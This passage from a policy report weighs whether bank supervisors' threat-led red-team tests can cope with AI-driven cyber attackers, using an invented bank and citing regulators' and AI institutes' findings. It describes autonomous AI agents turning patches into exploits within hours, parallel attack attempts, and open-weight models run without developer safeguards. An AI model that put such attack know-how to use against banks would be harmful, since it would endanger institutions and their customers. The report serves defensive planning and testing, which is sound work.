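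This silence is weaker than an endorsement, because supervisors who had not yet thought about threat-led tests could have written the same letters as supervisors who were satisfied with them. The ECB's position is a little clearer, because Buch's defence of DORA covers the testing duty along with the rest of the act.

Without new legislation, authorities could ask for tests sooner, update their surveys of threats more often and press banks to finish repairs. The European rules set no deadline for those repairs.

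The test itself is harder to shorten, because the attack alone must last at least twelve weeks. Banks can therefore speed up mostly in what they do between tests.

### Why the present rules might be enough

Supervisors can point to evidence that AI has so far mainly helped attackers do familiar things. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), the American telecoms company's annual study of security incidents, uses data from the AI developer Anthropic on 793 malicious users whom Anthropic caught between March 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic sorted their requests using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. The median user sought help with about 15 of them.

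Verizon then counted how many known malicious programs already used each technique. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique used by at most one known program. Verizon concluded that defenders have to keep pace with faster attacks but don't need to reinvent their defences.

This measure is better at detecting unusual techniques than unusual attacks, and it can only register methods already in the catalogue. The catalogue has no entry for an agent that runs a whole attack or selects its own targets, although Anthropic found that such behaviour distinguishes the most dangerous users, as Crisanto and colleagues note. An AI attacker could combine fifteen familiar techniques at a speed no defender has faced. The data also end two months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company initially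 gave it only to selected organisations. The finding fits the supervisors' position, since they accept that speed has changed, but it doesn't show that defenders can keep up.

Verizon's figures on how attackers get in support the case for faster patching more directly. They cover more than 22,000 confirmed breaches (incidents in which data reached someone unauthorised) from November 2024 to October 2025. Among breaches that did not arise from mistakes or from staff misusing their access, 31% began with attackers exploiting a vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier, and 13% began with the use of stolen credentials, such as passwords.

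The figures need some care:

- **Exploited flaws (31%).** News reports often equate this with unpatched software, but the category is exploitation of any vulnerability, which can include zero-days.
- **Stolen credentials (13%).** Part of the fall from 22% reflects a new category for pretexting, in which an attacker deceives someone with an invented story. Without this change, the figure would have been 16%. Stolen credentials also played a role at some stage in 39% of breaches.
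- **Critical flaws fully fixed (26%).** "Critical" here means that the flaw is on a list, kept by the American cyber security agency CISA, of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. "Fully fixed" means that an organisation patched every affected system. Organisations had done nothing about 16% of the listed flaws in their systems, and had partly fixed the remaining 58%.

The third figure was 38% a year earlier. It comes from more than 13,000 organisations in many industries, so banks may do better or worse. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. One reason is that the median organisation had 16 listed flaws to fix, up from 11 the year before.

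Exploited flaws have a much smaller lead in finance. They were the entry point in 22% of the sector's breaches, compared with 20% for phishing and 15% for stolen credentials, according to American Banker's *Unpatched software is now the top way into banks* (2026). With at most 1,300 breaches in the sample, the two-point lead could be due to chance. Even perfect patching would leave most routes into banks open, including the helpdesk calls and fake login pages that red teams already try.

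Many of the flaws that attackers use are old. Verizon examined 991 listed flaws with recent signs of exploitation and found that attackers were using nearly half of them almost every day. Four-fifths of those had been public since before 2024. One unpatched firewall flaw let criminals into Marquis Software Solutions, a supplier to American financial institutions. American Banker reports that they stole data on about 824,000 customers of 80 banks and credit unions. Ordinary precautions could also have closed many of the holes used in an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government agencies. A bank that leaves a known flaw open for 43 days gives both human and AI attackers time to find it, so faster repairs would help against both.

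Supervisors also have a practical reason to avoid rules about particular technologies. DORA began to apply more than two years after it was adopted. Crisanto and colleagues point out that OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models only 50 days after releasing a cyber security version of GPT-5.5. A law that defined AI attackers by the models of 2026 would probably be out of date before it took effect.

Threat-led tests avoid this problem because each one draws its scenarios from new intelligence. Anand and colleagues report that in October the security company CrowdStrike said a person in China had probably used a Chinese AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks. A European intelligence provider that considered a similar attacker relevant to its client could therefore include it in the ordinary scenarios instead of saving it for the scenario-X.

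However, technology-neutral wording only permits an up-to-date test, and the provider and the bank still have to choose an up-to-date scenario. The argument is weaker still for the numbers in the rules, such as the three years between tests, because they can go out of date even though they don't refer to any technology.

### When faster patching meets the duty to test changes

The main objection to "the same but faster" is that a bank cannot safely install every patch immediately. DORA also requires institutions to test, assess and approve system changes in a controlled way, because a faulty patch can stop payments just as an attacker can. The FCA, Bank of England and Treasury want faster repairs "while mitigating the operational risks from doing so", and Buch asks for rapid changes that keep systems stable. The FCA suggests that firms check whether they can speed up their processes without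 causing instability, but leaves that judgement to them.

Suppose the maker of Lindhafen's payment gateway publishes a patch on Monday morning. The bank normally spends four days testing a patch on a copy of the system and one day approving it. If an AI attacker has an exploit by Monday evening, as in the bank's fourth scenario, halving the five days still leaves the gateway open to attack for about two days. Installing the patch untested would avoid this delay but might bring the gateway down. Instant payments run all night, so the bank has no quiet period in which to try it. Meanwhile, more patches arrive on Tuesday and Wednesday.

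Judging by Verizon's data, organisations may already be near the limit of how fast they can fix flaws. From 2022 to 2025, between 60% and 70% of listed flaws were still open a week after detection, and the share barely changed despite three years of new tools and better procedures. Verizon tentatively compares this limit to the speed of light. But a joint group of British authorities and firms expects repair times to shrink from weeks to days and sometimes hours, according to Crisanto and colleagues.

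The limit may not be permanent, because Verizon links it to current resources and its data predate the most capable models. Those models might help defenders write and test patches as well as find flaws. The data also don't show that testing causes most of the delay. The median of 43 days probably includes a good deal of waiting, which a bank can cut without testing any less.

Defenders of the present approach can also argue that banks don't need to repair every flaw equally fast. Verizon found that attackers are about half as likely to return to a flaw once 30 days have passed since its last known use, and the likelihood keeps falling after that. Banks can therefore fix recently exploited flaws first, especially on internet-facing systems. But AI makes it harder to decide which repairs can wait. Firms told the FCA that frontier models can combine several lower-rated flaws into a serious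 route of attack, so a flaw that looks unimportant alone may not be safe to postpone.

If a patch must wait, BaFin accepts suitable temporary measures instead. Lindhafen could restrict which computers may connect to the gateway, or watch it more closely, while testing continues. It could also take the gateway offline for an hour and tell customers why. Crisanto and colleagues note that the Institute of International Finance, a trade association, favours patching outside the usual maintenance hours and wants people to see planned downtime as responsible practice rather than failure. If supervisors agreed, they would be changing how much disruption they tolerate, which goes beyond applying the same standards faster.

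None of this stops an attacker who exploits a zero-day. The bank then depends on noticing and containing the intruder, and Buch advises banks to assume that their outer defences will fail. In 2025, criminals took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first system they entered to another, according to CrowdStrike figures that Crisanto and colleagues cite. Lindhafen's analyst took eight days to notice the stolen administrator password. A threat-led test can reveal that kind of delay, which would not show up in a record of how quickly the bank installs patches.

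## The case for redesigning the tests around AI attackers

Lindhafen's red team obtained the administrator's password on 22 September and first used it against the payment gateway on 30 September. An AI agent could have tried it within minutes. The test therefore showed how the bank copes with intruders who work at human speed. Supporters of a redesign doubt that this is still the most useful thing to know, and they want tests to represent attackers that move much faster and can make many attempts at once.

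No financial authority has adopted this view in full, but several have published parts of the argument. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, has described in detail what has changed.

### How defenders lost their head start

Banks have always needed time to install patches, and until recently they usually had it. According to the ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), someone who finds a serious flaw normally reports it privately to the software's maker, who often has 90 days to prepare a patch before the flaw becomes public. Even then, attackers may have only a theoretical description to work from. In its formal warning, *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), the ESRB says that experts used to need days or weeks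 to turn a flaw into a usable exploit. Banks used that time to test and install the patch.

AI models shorten this period and also find flaws in large numbers. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had identified 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software with Claude Mythos Preview and reported 1,596 of them to the software's maintainers, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about twenty times its usual number. Defenders found these flaws, but each resulting patch adds work for every bank that uses the software. Banks normally assess flaws one by one, considering how severe each is and what installing the fix might affect. The ESRB expects the number of critical flaws to overload this process.

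Patches can also help attackers, because the changed code shows roughly where the flaw was. The ESRB says that current models can consistently work backwards from a patch to the flaw, and can go from patch to working exploit in much less than a day. A bank may then face what the ESRB calls an unpatchable time window, in which nobody can develop, test and install a fix before attackers are ready. Lindhafen, which needs five days to test and approve a patch for its payment gateway, would regularly be in this position.

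The ESRB concludes that systemic cyber risk has risen and that "no fully effective mitigation framework currently exists". It is concerned that one bank cannot contain a flaw in software that many banks share, not that patches and monitoring have stopped working. In its view, AI developers, software makers, banks and authorities would have to act together. The ESRB expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but acknowledges that there is limited data on how the models perform in the real world.

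In its warning, the ESRB lists threat-led tests among the existing testing frameworks and promises only to consider whether such frameworks should reflect the new developments. It does not call the tests obsolete either, so the case for a redesign depends on a further argument about how the tests represent an attacker.

### Where an AI attacker strains the test

A threat intelligence report draws mainly on past campaigns, which are a good guide as long as attackers' skills change slowly. A group that relies on AI can improve as soon as it switches to a new model. The ESRB also expects people who could never have run an advanced operation before to be able to target a particular institution on a fairly small budget. These attackers might have no record of attacking banks, so a provider who studied only past campaigns would miss them.

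The cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned in June that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* on 1 December. fromIT, a British IT security company, reports in *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* that the Centre considers a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. But a bank whose last threat-led test was in 2025 may not receive another intelligence report until 2028.

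The number of attempts matters as well. Lindhafen's red team works through four scenarios, largely one after another, so the bank's analysts rarely face more than one intrusion at a time. An AI attacker can run many copies of the same agent at once. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, estimates that one long attempt on a simulated company network cost $46 with GLM-5.2. This was the strongest open-weight model AISI had tested by mid-2026.

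If each attempt on a bank has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of four will succeed about 19% of the time, and at least one of twenty about 64%. A bank could therefore withstand all four scenarios in a test and still be likely to be breached by an attacker that makes twenty attempts. The real difference would probably be smaller, because copies of one model tend to get stuck at the same obstacles. GLM-5.2, for example, stalled on average around the eleventh of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack.

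Faster attacks strain the defenders more than the red team. Attackers sometimes move from the first system they enter to another within seconds and begin copying data within minutes, according to CrowdStrike figures in the International Monetary Fund's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026), by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues. When Lindhafen's analyst asked for permission to disconnect the payment gateway, the human testers were slow enough that there was time to discuss it. Against a much faster intruder, the bank might have to let software disconnect the gateway without approval, and accept that a false alarm would then stop customers' payments. The ESRB describes the same dilemma. A test at human speed doesn't force a bank to find out whether it has made the right choice about what software can do without approval.

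However, a fast attacker is also easier to notice, since a burst of activity at night looks stranger than one login. Andrew Bailey (2026), the Bank of England's governor, told Parliament's Treasury Committee in July that the most advanced models still seemed to struggle to work reliably and covertly in demanding real-world conditions. That evidence is already dated, as fromIT reports that an AI model has since broken into a hardened British test network on every run. Some attackers will still prefer to move slowly, whether or not they use AI. The twelve-week covert attack still represents them well, so a redesigned test would need a fast phase in addition to the slow one.

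The paperwork after the attack takes even longer. Lindhafen submits its remediation plan on 27 March 2028, six months after the red team found the password. The plan ranks repairs by how dangerous each weakness seemed in the autumn. By spring, a new model may be able to combine two weaknesses that the bank ranked lowest.

### The arithmetic of a three-year cycle

AISI tracks progress by the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by the time human experts would need. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it estimated in February 2026 that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, separately estimated a doubling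 time of 5.7 months.

Growth over a period is two raised to the power of the number of doublings, which is the period's length divided by the doubling time. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, 36 months contain about 7.7 doublings, which gives a factor of roughly 200. With a doubling time of eight months, they contain only 4.5 doublings, which gives a factor of about 23.

| Doubling time | Growth in 9 months | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 36 months |
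|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 3.8-fold | 5.9-fold | about 200-fold |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus Research) | 3.0-fold | 4.3-fold | about 80-fold |
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 2.2-fold | 2.8-fold | about 23-fold |

The first column of results covers roughly the time between the approval of Lindhafen's intelligence report and its attestation, and the last covers the normal interval between European tests. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, would succeed four times out of five at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. A 200-fold increase would raise those 16 minutes to about 54 hours, and a 23-fold increase would raise them to about six hours.

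These figures illustrate how quickly a test could become outdated, but they don't forecast what attackers will be able to do in three years. AISI describes its curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law. It fitted the curve to a small number of models released over less than a year and a half, and small changes in the estimated doubling time have large effects over three years. Leaving out any one model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which would mean growth of about 150-fold to 440-fold over 36 months.

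The trend may also have changed already. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than either of AISI's estimates implied, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. AISI's longest task takes an expert twelve hours, so it would need new tasks to measure an increase close to 200-fold.

A model that can handle tasks 200 times as long is not 200 times as likely to break into a bank, especially since AISI measured these lengths on self-contained exercises. The calculation also leaves out defenders, who can use the same models to find and fix their flaws.

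Many attackers will have to use open-weight models, but this makes little difference here. AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If that gap stays constant, these attackers will reach each level of ability a few months later, but their abilities will still grow by the same factor between one test and the next.

Judging by the table, more frequent tests would also solve only part of the problem. Even with a test every year, the length of tasks would grow three- to sixfold between tests, and it could almost quadruple during a single test. Authorities might gain more by ensuring that the description of the attacker is up to date on the day the attack starts.

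### What an AI attacker profile would specify

In Lindhafen's fourth scenario, an attacker's AI agent turns a new patch into an exploit within hours. The scenario doesn't specify the agent's model, budget or number of attempts. Two red teams could play this attacker so differently that nobody could compare their results. The table shows how the intelligence provider might rewrite the scenario. Both the bank and the figures are invented.

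| Item | Original scenario | Rewritten profile |
|---|---|---|
| People behind the attack | Not specified | A criminal group with ordinary programming skills and no record of attacking banks |
| Model class | "An AI agent" | The most capable open-weight model available on the day the attack begins |
| Access to open weights | Not specified | The group runs its own copy, without the developer's safeguards |
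| Budget | Not specified | $5,000 for computing over thirteen weeks |
| Degree of autonomy | Not specified | The group selects the bank and the goal; the agent decides everything else |
| Parallel attempts | Not specified | Up to 20 at a time |
| Time from patch to exploit | "Within hours" | Eight hours |

The profile defines the model by date instead of by name, so it stays current if a stronger model appears between July, when the test manager approves the intelligence report, and mid-August, when the attack begins. It also makes clear that this group doesn't have the best model. A state-backed attacker might have a stolen copy of a closed model, and would need a separate profile.

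When the group runs its own copy of the model, the developer can't watch for misuse or ban the group. AISI reports that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of recent open-weight models.

How many attempts a budget covers depends on the model. At the prices AISI reports, $5,000 would pay for just over 100 long attempts with GLM-5.2, fewer than 60 with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, or about 4,200 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight one. The group could also spend the money on fewer but longer attempts, since AISI expects the newest models to get further if they can keep working. A provider who wrote only "well funded" would leave all these choices to the red team.

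Autonomy affects how much time the defenders have, because an agent that must wait for a person to approve each step gives the bank minutes or hours every time. The ESRB notes that an automated attack may consist of several agents running in a fixed sequence, with none of them planning the whole attack, and a profile should specify which kind of attack it covers. A person must be able to stop the attack during a live test, so the red team can only approximate full autonomy.

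Lindhafen could use this profile without putting an AI agent on its red team. Whenever a supplier publishes a serious patch for any of the bank's internet-facing software, the control team could wait eight hours and, if the bank has not yet installed it, give the human testers limited access to the affected system as a leg-up, as if an exploit had worked. On the payment gateway, this access could not include administrator rights, because those are one of the flags. Nobody would need to build a real exploit, and the scenario would no longer depend on a patch for one particular product. The bank would learn whether it notices an intruder on a system it has had no time to patch.

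Human testers would find it much harder to imitate twenty attempts at once. They could script some of the steps, but scripts don't adapt when something fails. A full version of the profile therefore probably requires AI agents, and European testers may not always be able to get the best ones. In July, the ESRB reported that Anthropic had withdrawn its latest models from EU institutions because of American export controls, and warned that early access to future models could not be taken for granted.

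The present rules let a test include only one such profile without evidence of a real attacker, so a bank wanting to test itself against both the criminal group and the state-backed attacker would need evidence for at least one of them. Supporters of a redesign could reasonably ask the European Commission to relax this limit, because AI makes evidence about past attackers less reliable. But the limit also keeps providers from filling a test with frightening but implausible attackers.

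### What authorities have begun to change

Britain was early to announce AI scenarios for its tests. On 1 April 2026, six days before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the Bank of England told the Treasury Committee by letter that it was working to include AI scenarios in "various forms of cyber and operational testing". In the same letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the deputy governor for financial stability, mentioned that a joint group of authorities and firms had published two scenarios of attackers using new AI technologies, for firms to include in their own tests.

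The Bank repeated the plan in July without naming any test. In its summary of the Bank's report, the trade body UK Finance (2026) said that the Bank was considering AI scenarios for tests including CBEST and STAR-FS. In its own description, the Bank puts more weight on attacks that disrupt many firms at once or spread through technology suppliers. These are hard to reproduce in a covert test of one firm and are better suited to a cyber stress test.

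Bailey added that AI raises the standard for a "severe but plausible" scenario, the level of disruption British firms have to prepare for. Firms may therefore have to show that they can recover from faster and more complex attacks, even if the CBEST procedure stays the same.

The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which coordinate the supervision of banks, insurers and securities markets in the EU, published *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) on 31 July. They call DORA a solid foundation, but they want tests of operational resilience to move towards "AI-enhanced threat scenarios". They also suggest that institutions could add AI to their red teams' existing staff and tools. Most of the practical advice is in an annex of examples, which the ESAs say creates no new requirements. The three-year interval, the twelve-week minimum and the limit on forward-looking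 scenarios remain in place.

Hong Kong's new Cyber Resilience Testing Framework concentrates on response and recovery and isn't a red-team test. The HKMA reasons that faster and more intense attacks make breaches more likely. Its *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats* (2026) sets late 2026 as the target for a first trial with selected institutions. The framework complements the existing tests, so iCAST would continue to test whether banks can keep attackers out or detect them.

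The ESAs want tests to use more realistic attackers, while the HKMA wants banks to practise recovering from successful attacks. The Bank of England is pursuing both. If the ESRB's account of lost time is right, recovery may be more urgent, because a bank that cannot patch in time will sometimes have to rebuild its systems.

### Continuous testing or deep tests every few years

Some of the strain comes from how infrequent the tests are, so one possible answer is to test continuously. The ESAs warn that AI-driven attackers can learn from failed attempts and exploit the gaps between scheduled checks. They say periodic checks, such as annual penetration tests and compliance audits, may not be enough, and encourage institutions to move towards continuous or nearly continuous monitoring where they can. They don't mention threat-led tests in this passage, and they recommend periodic resilience testing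 elsewhere in the same annex.

In continuous testing, automated tools or AI agents would probe a bank's systems every day. If an administrator at Lindhafen accidentally opened a connection to the internet on a Tuesday, the bank might know by Wednesday. Today, a red team might not find the mistake for up to three years, unless an ordinary scan or penetration test caught it first. Testers would also use new models as they appeared, which would largely solve the problem of outdated attackers.

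The computing for such probes would be cheap, about $17,000 a year for one long attempt every day at AISI's price for GLM-5.2. Staff would cost more, because people have to supervise the agents, check whether each finding is genuine and arrange the repair. Firms have already told the FCA that they struggle to keep up with the flaws AI finds, and a bank with many unrepaired flaws gains little from finding more. Smaller institutions would find this hardest, because part of the cost is the same whatever their size.

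Constant testing would also be harder to keep secret. A control team can mislead its colleagues for several months, but hardly for years. Once analysts know that a test is always under way, they may mistake a real intruder for a tester. The bank could tell them to treat every alarm as real. This would make them more alert than analysts at a bank without such tests, but if the tests never stopped, that alertness would be normal for the bank and would no longer distort the results. It would be harder to hide the control team's interventions after an alarm. In September 2027, the control team could quietly prevent Lindhafen's analyst from disconnecting the payment gateway. If it had to do so every week, the analysts would soon realize that the alarms came from a test.

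Constant probing also produces constant alarms, and people who see hundreds of harmless alarms pay less attention to the next one. The ESAs touch on this when they recommend comprehensive logging "while avoiding data overload". A bank could mark the traffic from its own tests so that the monitoring software ignores it, but then the bank would no longer be testing whether anyone notices an attack. A real attacker who copied the mark could also go unnoticed. Running the probes on a copy of the systems would avoid both problems, though the copy would have no customers and probably no analysts watching it.

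Continuous testing is therefore best at finding technical weaknesses, which change from day to day. It is much worse at showing whether a helpdesk employee will resist a persuasive caller, or whether managers will agree to stop payments. Testing those responses requires a covert test with a believable story, and the results probably change more slowly than the software. Lindhafen could run automated probes on copies of its systems all year and keep the deep test for its staff and their decisions.

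A bank could also run short, covert tests between the deep ones when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable open-weight model. CBEST similarly allows a test after an incident. After such a release, Lindhafen's red team might spend two weeks on the rewritten fourth scenario alone, with most of the preparation already done. But these releases may come several times a year and affect every bank at once, so supervisors would have to decide which banks to test first.

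## The case for testing shared providers and the whole sector

The company that hosts Lindhafen's payment software also hosts payment software for eleven other banks. In the second scenario of Lindhafen's test, the red team came in through that company's maintenance connection. The bank learned how well it copes with an intruder on that route, but the test didn't cover an intruder who uses all twelve banks' connections on the same afternoon. The host has promised each customer a team of engineers within an hour of a serious incident, but it has enough engineers for only three teams.

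Advocates of testing suppliers and the whole sector think the main danger is simultaneous failure at many firms. One of three scenarios the Bank of England set out in July supports them. In it, AI attackers still can't reliably break into well-defended targets on their own, and large institutions strengthen their defences considerably. Systemic risk still persists because problems reach many firms at once through smaller shared suppliers, common software, or shared telecoms and energy networks. Even without a break-in, a supplier that shut down a service as a precaution could disrupt its customers in much the same way. Every bank could therefore do well in its own threat-led test while the sector remained at risk.

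### Safer banks in a more fragile system

Sharing a supplier often makes sense for an individual bank. According to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026), the ECB acknowledged in November that large providers may have privileged access to the most advanced AI models and the expertise to protect their customers with them. But a choice that lowers the risk for each bank can raise it for the financial system as a whole.

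Suppose ten banks run their own systems, and each has a 2% chance of a serious outage in any year. If the outages are independent, the chance that five or more banks suffer one in the same year is less than one in a million. Now suppose all ten move to a provider with a 1% chance of a serious outage. Each bank has halved its risk, but the chance that all ten have an outage at once is now one in a hundred. Real providers divide their services between separate data centres, so many of their failures reach only some customers, but sharing a provider still makes simultaneous outages more likely.

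A supervisor who tests the ten banks separately would see only the improvement.

Figures on past incidents give this argument moderate support. About one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with an outside supplier, according to the ECB analysis that EconoTimes describes. The first annual report on incidents under DORA attributes a third of IT failures to third parties, according to Walker's *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (2026). Most incidents therefore didn't begin with a third party, and the ECB found that malicious acts caused a fairly small share of the major ones. But these percentages don't show how many banks each incident hit at once. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* notes that a single cloud outage in October 2025 affected numerous financial firms.

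The ECB says that no cyber incident has yet become systemic in the euro area's banking system. It goes back to NotPetya, a destructive attack in 2017, for one of the few real examples of a major cyber crisis. The case for sector-wide testing therefore rests mostly on reasoning about how failures could spread. That is a weakness, but good data on systemic failures would only become available after such failures had happened.

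### What institutions have in common

Discussions of AI and concentration often run together three dependencies that fail in different ways.

| What many institutions share | How it could fail | What would reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| A model they use for everyday work | The model becomes unavailable, or makes the same mistake everywhere | A second model, or staff who can still do the work |
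| A model they use for cyber defence | They lose it while attackers keep theirs | A second model, including an open-weight one |
| Software that an AI attacker can break | One flaw opens many institutions at once | Different software, faster joint repairs, practised recovery |

Financial institutions use AI for everyday work such as credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management. ECB research published on 18 November found that institutions relying on the same technology could face shared risks even if they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). An outage could disrupt many of them at once. It would be harder to notice an update that made a model slightly worse at recognising a certain kind of fraud, which many banks would then miss in the same week. Replacing the model may take time. Raconteur's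 *Banking on AI resilience* argues that a provider becomes much harder to replace than traditional software once banks have built its models into their core workflows.

Dependence on an AI model for defence is newer. Even in its most favourable scenario, in which defenders stay ahead of attackers, the Bank of England sees a possible concentration risk if firms come to rely on a handful of AI providers to find and fix their flaws. Reliance on ordinary security software has already caused widespread disruption without any attack. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The ESRB cites estimates that it cost the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, more than $5 billion.

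The third dependency exists whether or not a bank uses AI. Financial institutions run much the same operating systems, databases and open-source components, so one flaw can lead to what the ESRB calls a clustering of successful attacks. They also tend to install the same patches at the same time. If a software maker publishes an urgent patch, Lindhafen and its eleven neighbours will all want to install it within a day, and if the patch is faulty they will all have outages soon afterwards. The Financial Policy Committee judged that patching could itself become a source of systemic risk, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026).

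Supervisors who worry about "AI concentration" could therefore want different things. A second model provider would help Lindhafen if the first one failed, but would not protect it from a flaw in its payment gateway.

### Measuring concentration

In 2024, the Bank of England and the FCA surveyed British firms about their use of AI and asked them to name their outside providers. The top three providers in each category accounted for 73% of mentions for cloud, 44% for models and 33% for data. On this measure, models were less concentrated than the cloud services they usually run on.

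The survey only counted names, so it gave a model that drafts emails the same weight as one that screens payments. It was also done well before Claude Mythos Preview, and does not show how many firms now depend on the same model for defence. The three percentages are not separate risks, either. A bank might buy one model directly from its developer and another through a cloud provider, and believe it has a backup, although both run in the same company's data centres.

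The EU has a more systematic source, because DORA requires institutions to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. Authorities can combine these registers to see which suppliers recur. The ESRB points out that some institutions don't have to keep a register, and that the registers may miss suppliers further down the chain, including open-source components. Lindhafen's register lists the hosting company, but it might not show that the host relies on a small firm in another country for its backup software, or that half of the host's competitors use the same firm.

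European authorities acknowledge that dependence on third-party providers is high. An ECB Banking Supervision (2025) speech warned that banks rely on a handful of cloud companies, in some cases for critical functions that are difficult or impossible to replace. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) mentions heavy reliance on "a small cluster of third-party providers". The European Banking Authority's *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies, cyber threats and private credit* (2026) reports that the three European Supervisory Authorities listed external dependencies among the main vulnerabilities in their autumn update. But the authorities have no published measure of how many critical functions would stop if a particular company stopped operating.

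### The export-control episode of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, a US export-control directive cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models. They got access back on 1 July.

European institutions had only recently gained such access. In spring, Anthropic and OpenAI offered their strongest cyber models only through controlled programmes, in which selected companies and governments could look for flaws in important software. According to the ESRB, most of the first participants were American. A few other jurisdictions followed, and EU institutions joined later, though not from every member state. Then the directive limited the models to US nationals. The ESRB reports that Anthropic suspended access for all its customers, not just foreign ones, to ensure compliance, which effectively halted its programme, Project Glasswing.

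Banks that rely on a closed AI model can all lose it at once, because the model runs on its developer's computers and the developer can withdraw it immediately. Software installed on a bank's own servers normally keeps working even when its maker runs into legal trouble. An attacker using an open-weight model would be unaffected by such a withdrawal. Raconteur notes that British banks' restricted access to Mythos, a milder version of the same problem, led the government's AI adviser to speak of a wake-up call.

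A red team could have attacked every bank in Europe on 11 June without finding this weakness, because it involved no intruder and no system flaw. The testers would have reported on how well each bank noticed and contained them, and some banks might have done so with help from the model they were about to lose.

A much simpler exercise could have revealed it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 reported flaws arrive every day, and that Lindhafen's analysts can assess 75 a day with a frontier model and 15 without it. If the bank lost access to the model for 19 days, 855 flaws would be left unassessed. Once the model returned, the analysts could clear only 15 of these a day while keeping up with new reports, so they would need another 57 days to catch up. The interruption would therefore affect the bank for about eleven weeks. The managers could work this out in an afternoon, and then decide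 whether to keep a weaker open-weight model in reserve.

The episode is better evidence of how access can fail than of how much harm such a failure causes. It was short, few European banks could have reorganised their defences around models they had only just received, and the ESRB describes no resulting incident. The ESRB nevertheless expects the problem to return. All but one of the leading AI providers used by the financial sector are headquartered outside the EU, and governments could start treating models with cyber capabilities as they treat other technologies with military uses.

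### One test for several customers

Existing rules allow banks to include a supplier in a threat-led test, but a supplier with hundreds of customers has good reason to hesitate. Article 26(4) of DORA allows pooled testing as an alternative if taking part in one bank's test could be expected to harm the quality or security of the supplier's services to customers outside DORA's scope, or the confidentiality of those customers' data.

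The bank and the supplier may then agree in writing that the supplier itself will hire an external red team. One designated institution directs the test on behalf of several customers. The test must cover the relevant services that support those customers' critical or important functions, and it counts as a threat-led test for each participant. Under DORA, the number of participants should also suit the complexity of the services.

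Lindhafen's host would benefit from a pooled test. If each of the twelve banks had to take part in a test every three years and every test included the host, red teams would attack it four times a year on average. A pooled test would replace twelve of those attacks with one and could go deeper. It could also find something that none of the separate tests was designed to find, such as an administrator's account that gives access to all twelve payment systems.

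The arrangement has drawbacks. Every participating bank needs somebody who knows about the test, so the secret is harder to keep. If the red team concentrates on the host, the banks' own helpdesks and analysts may get less attention in that cycle, even though the test counts for every bank. The test also still stops before it causes harm, so the red team would show that it could shut down twelve payment services, but the banks would have to imagine what followed.

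Pooled testing also requires the supplier's consent. Lindhafen can make participation a condition of its next contract, though a mid-sized bank may have little bargaining power over a large cloud company.

### Direct oversight of critical suppliers

Authorities have more leverage than a single customer. Under DORA, the European Supervisory Authorities designate critical technology providers, starting from the data in institutions' registers. The first list, from November 2025, named 19 providers and included neither Anthropic nor OpenAI. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered 'critical' tech providers to financial sector* mentions the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services.

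One of the three authorities acts as lead overseer for each provider. It can demand information, inspect premises and make recommendations, and it examines how the provider tests its own systems. It can fine a provider that withholds information or refuses an inspection. It cannot order the provider to follow a recommendation, but if the provider refuses, national supervisors can, as a last resort, require financial institutions to suspend or end their use of the service. This is a strong formal power, but using it against a large cloud company could cause the disruption that the regime is meant to prevent.

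Britain's regime for critical third parties took effect in practice only this year. The Treasury decides which companies it covers, usually on the regulators' recommendation (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*). Under the criteria in the Financial Services and Markets Act, it considers how important a company's services are and how many firms use them (HM Treasury, 2024). The company has three months to make its case, and the Treasury then has up to three more to decide (Linklaters, *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*).

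There have been two rounds of designations, described by Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*:

| Date | Companies |
|---|---|
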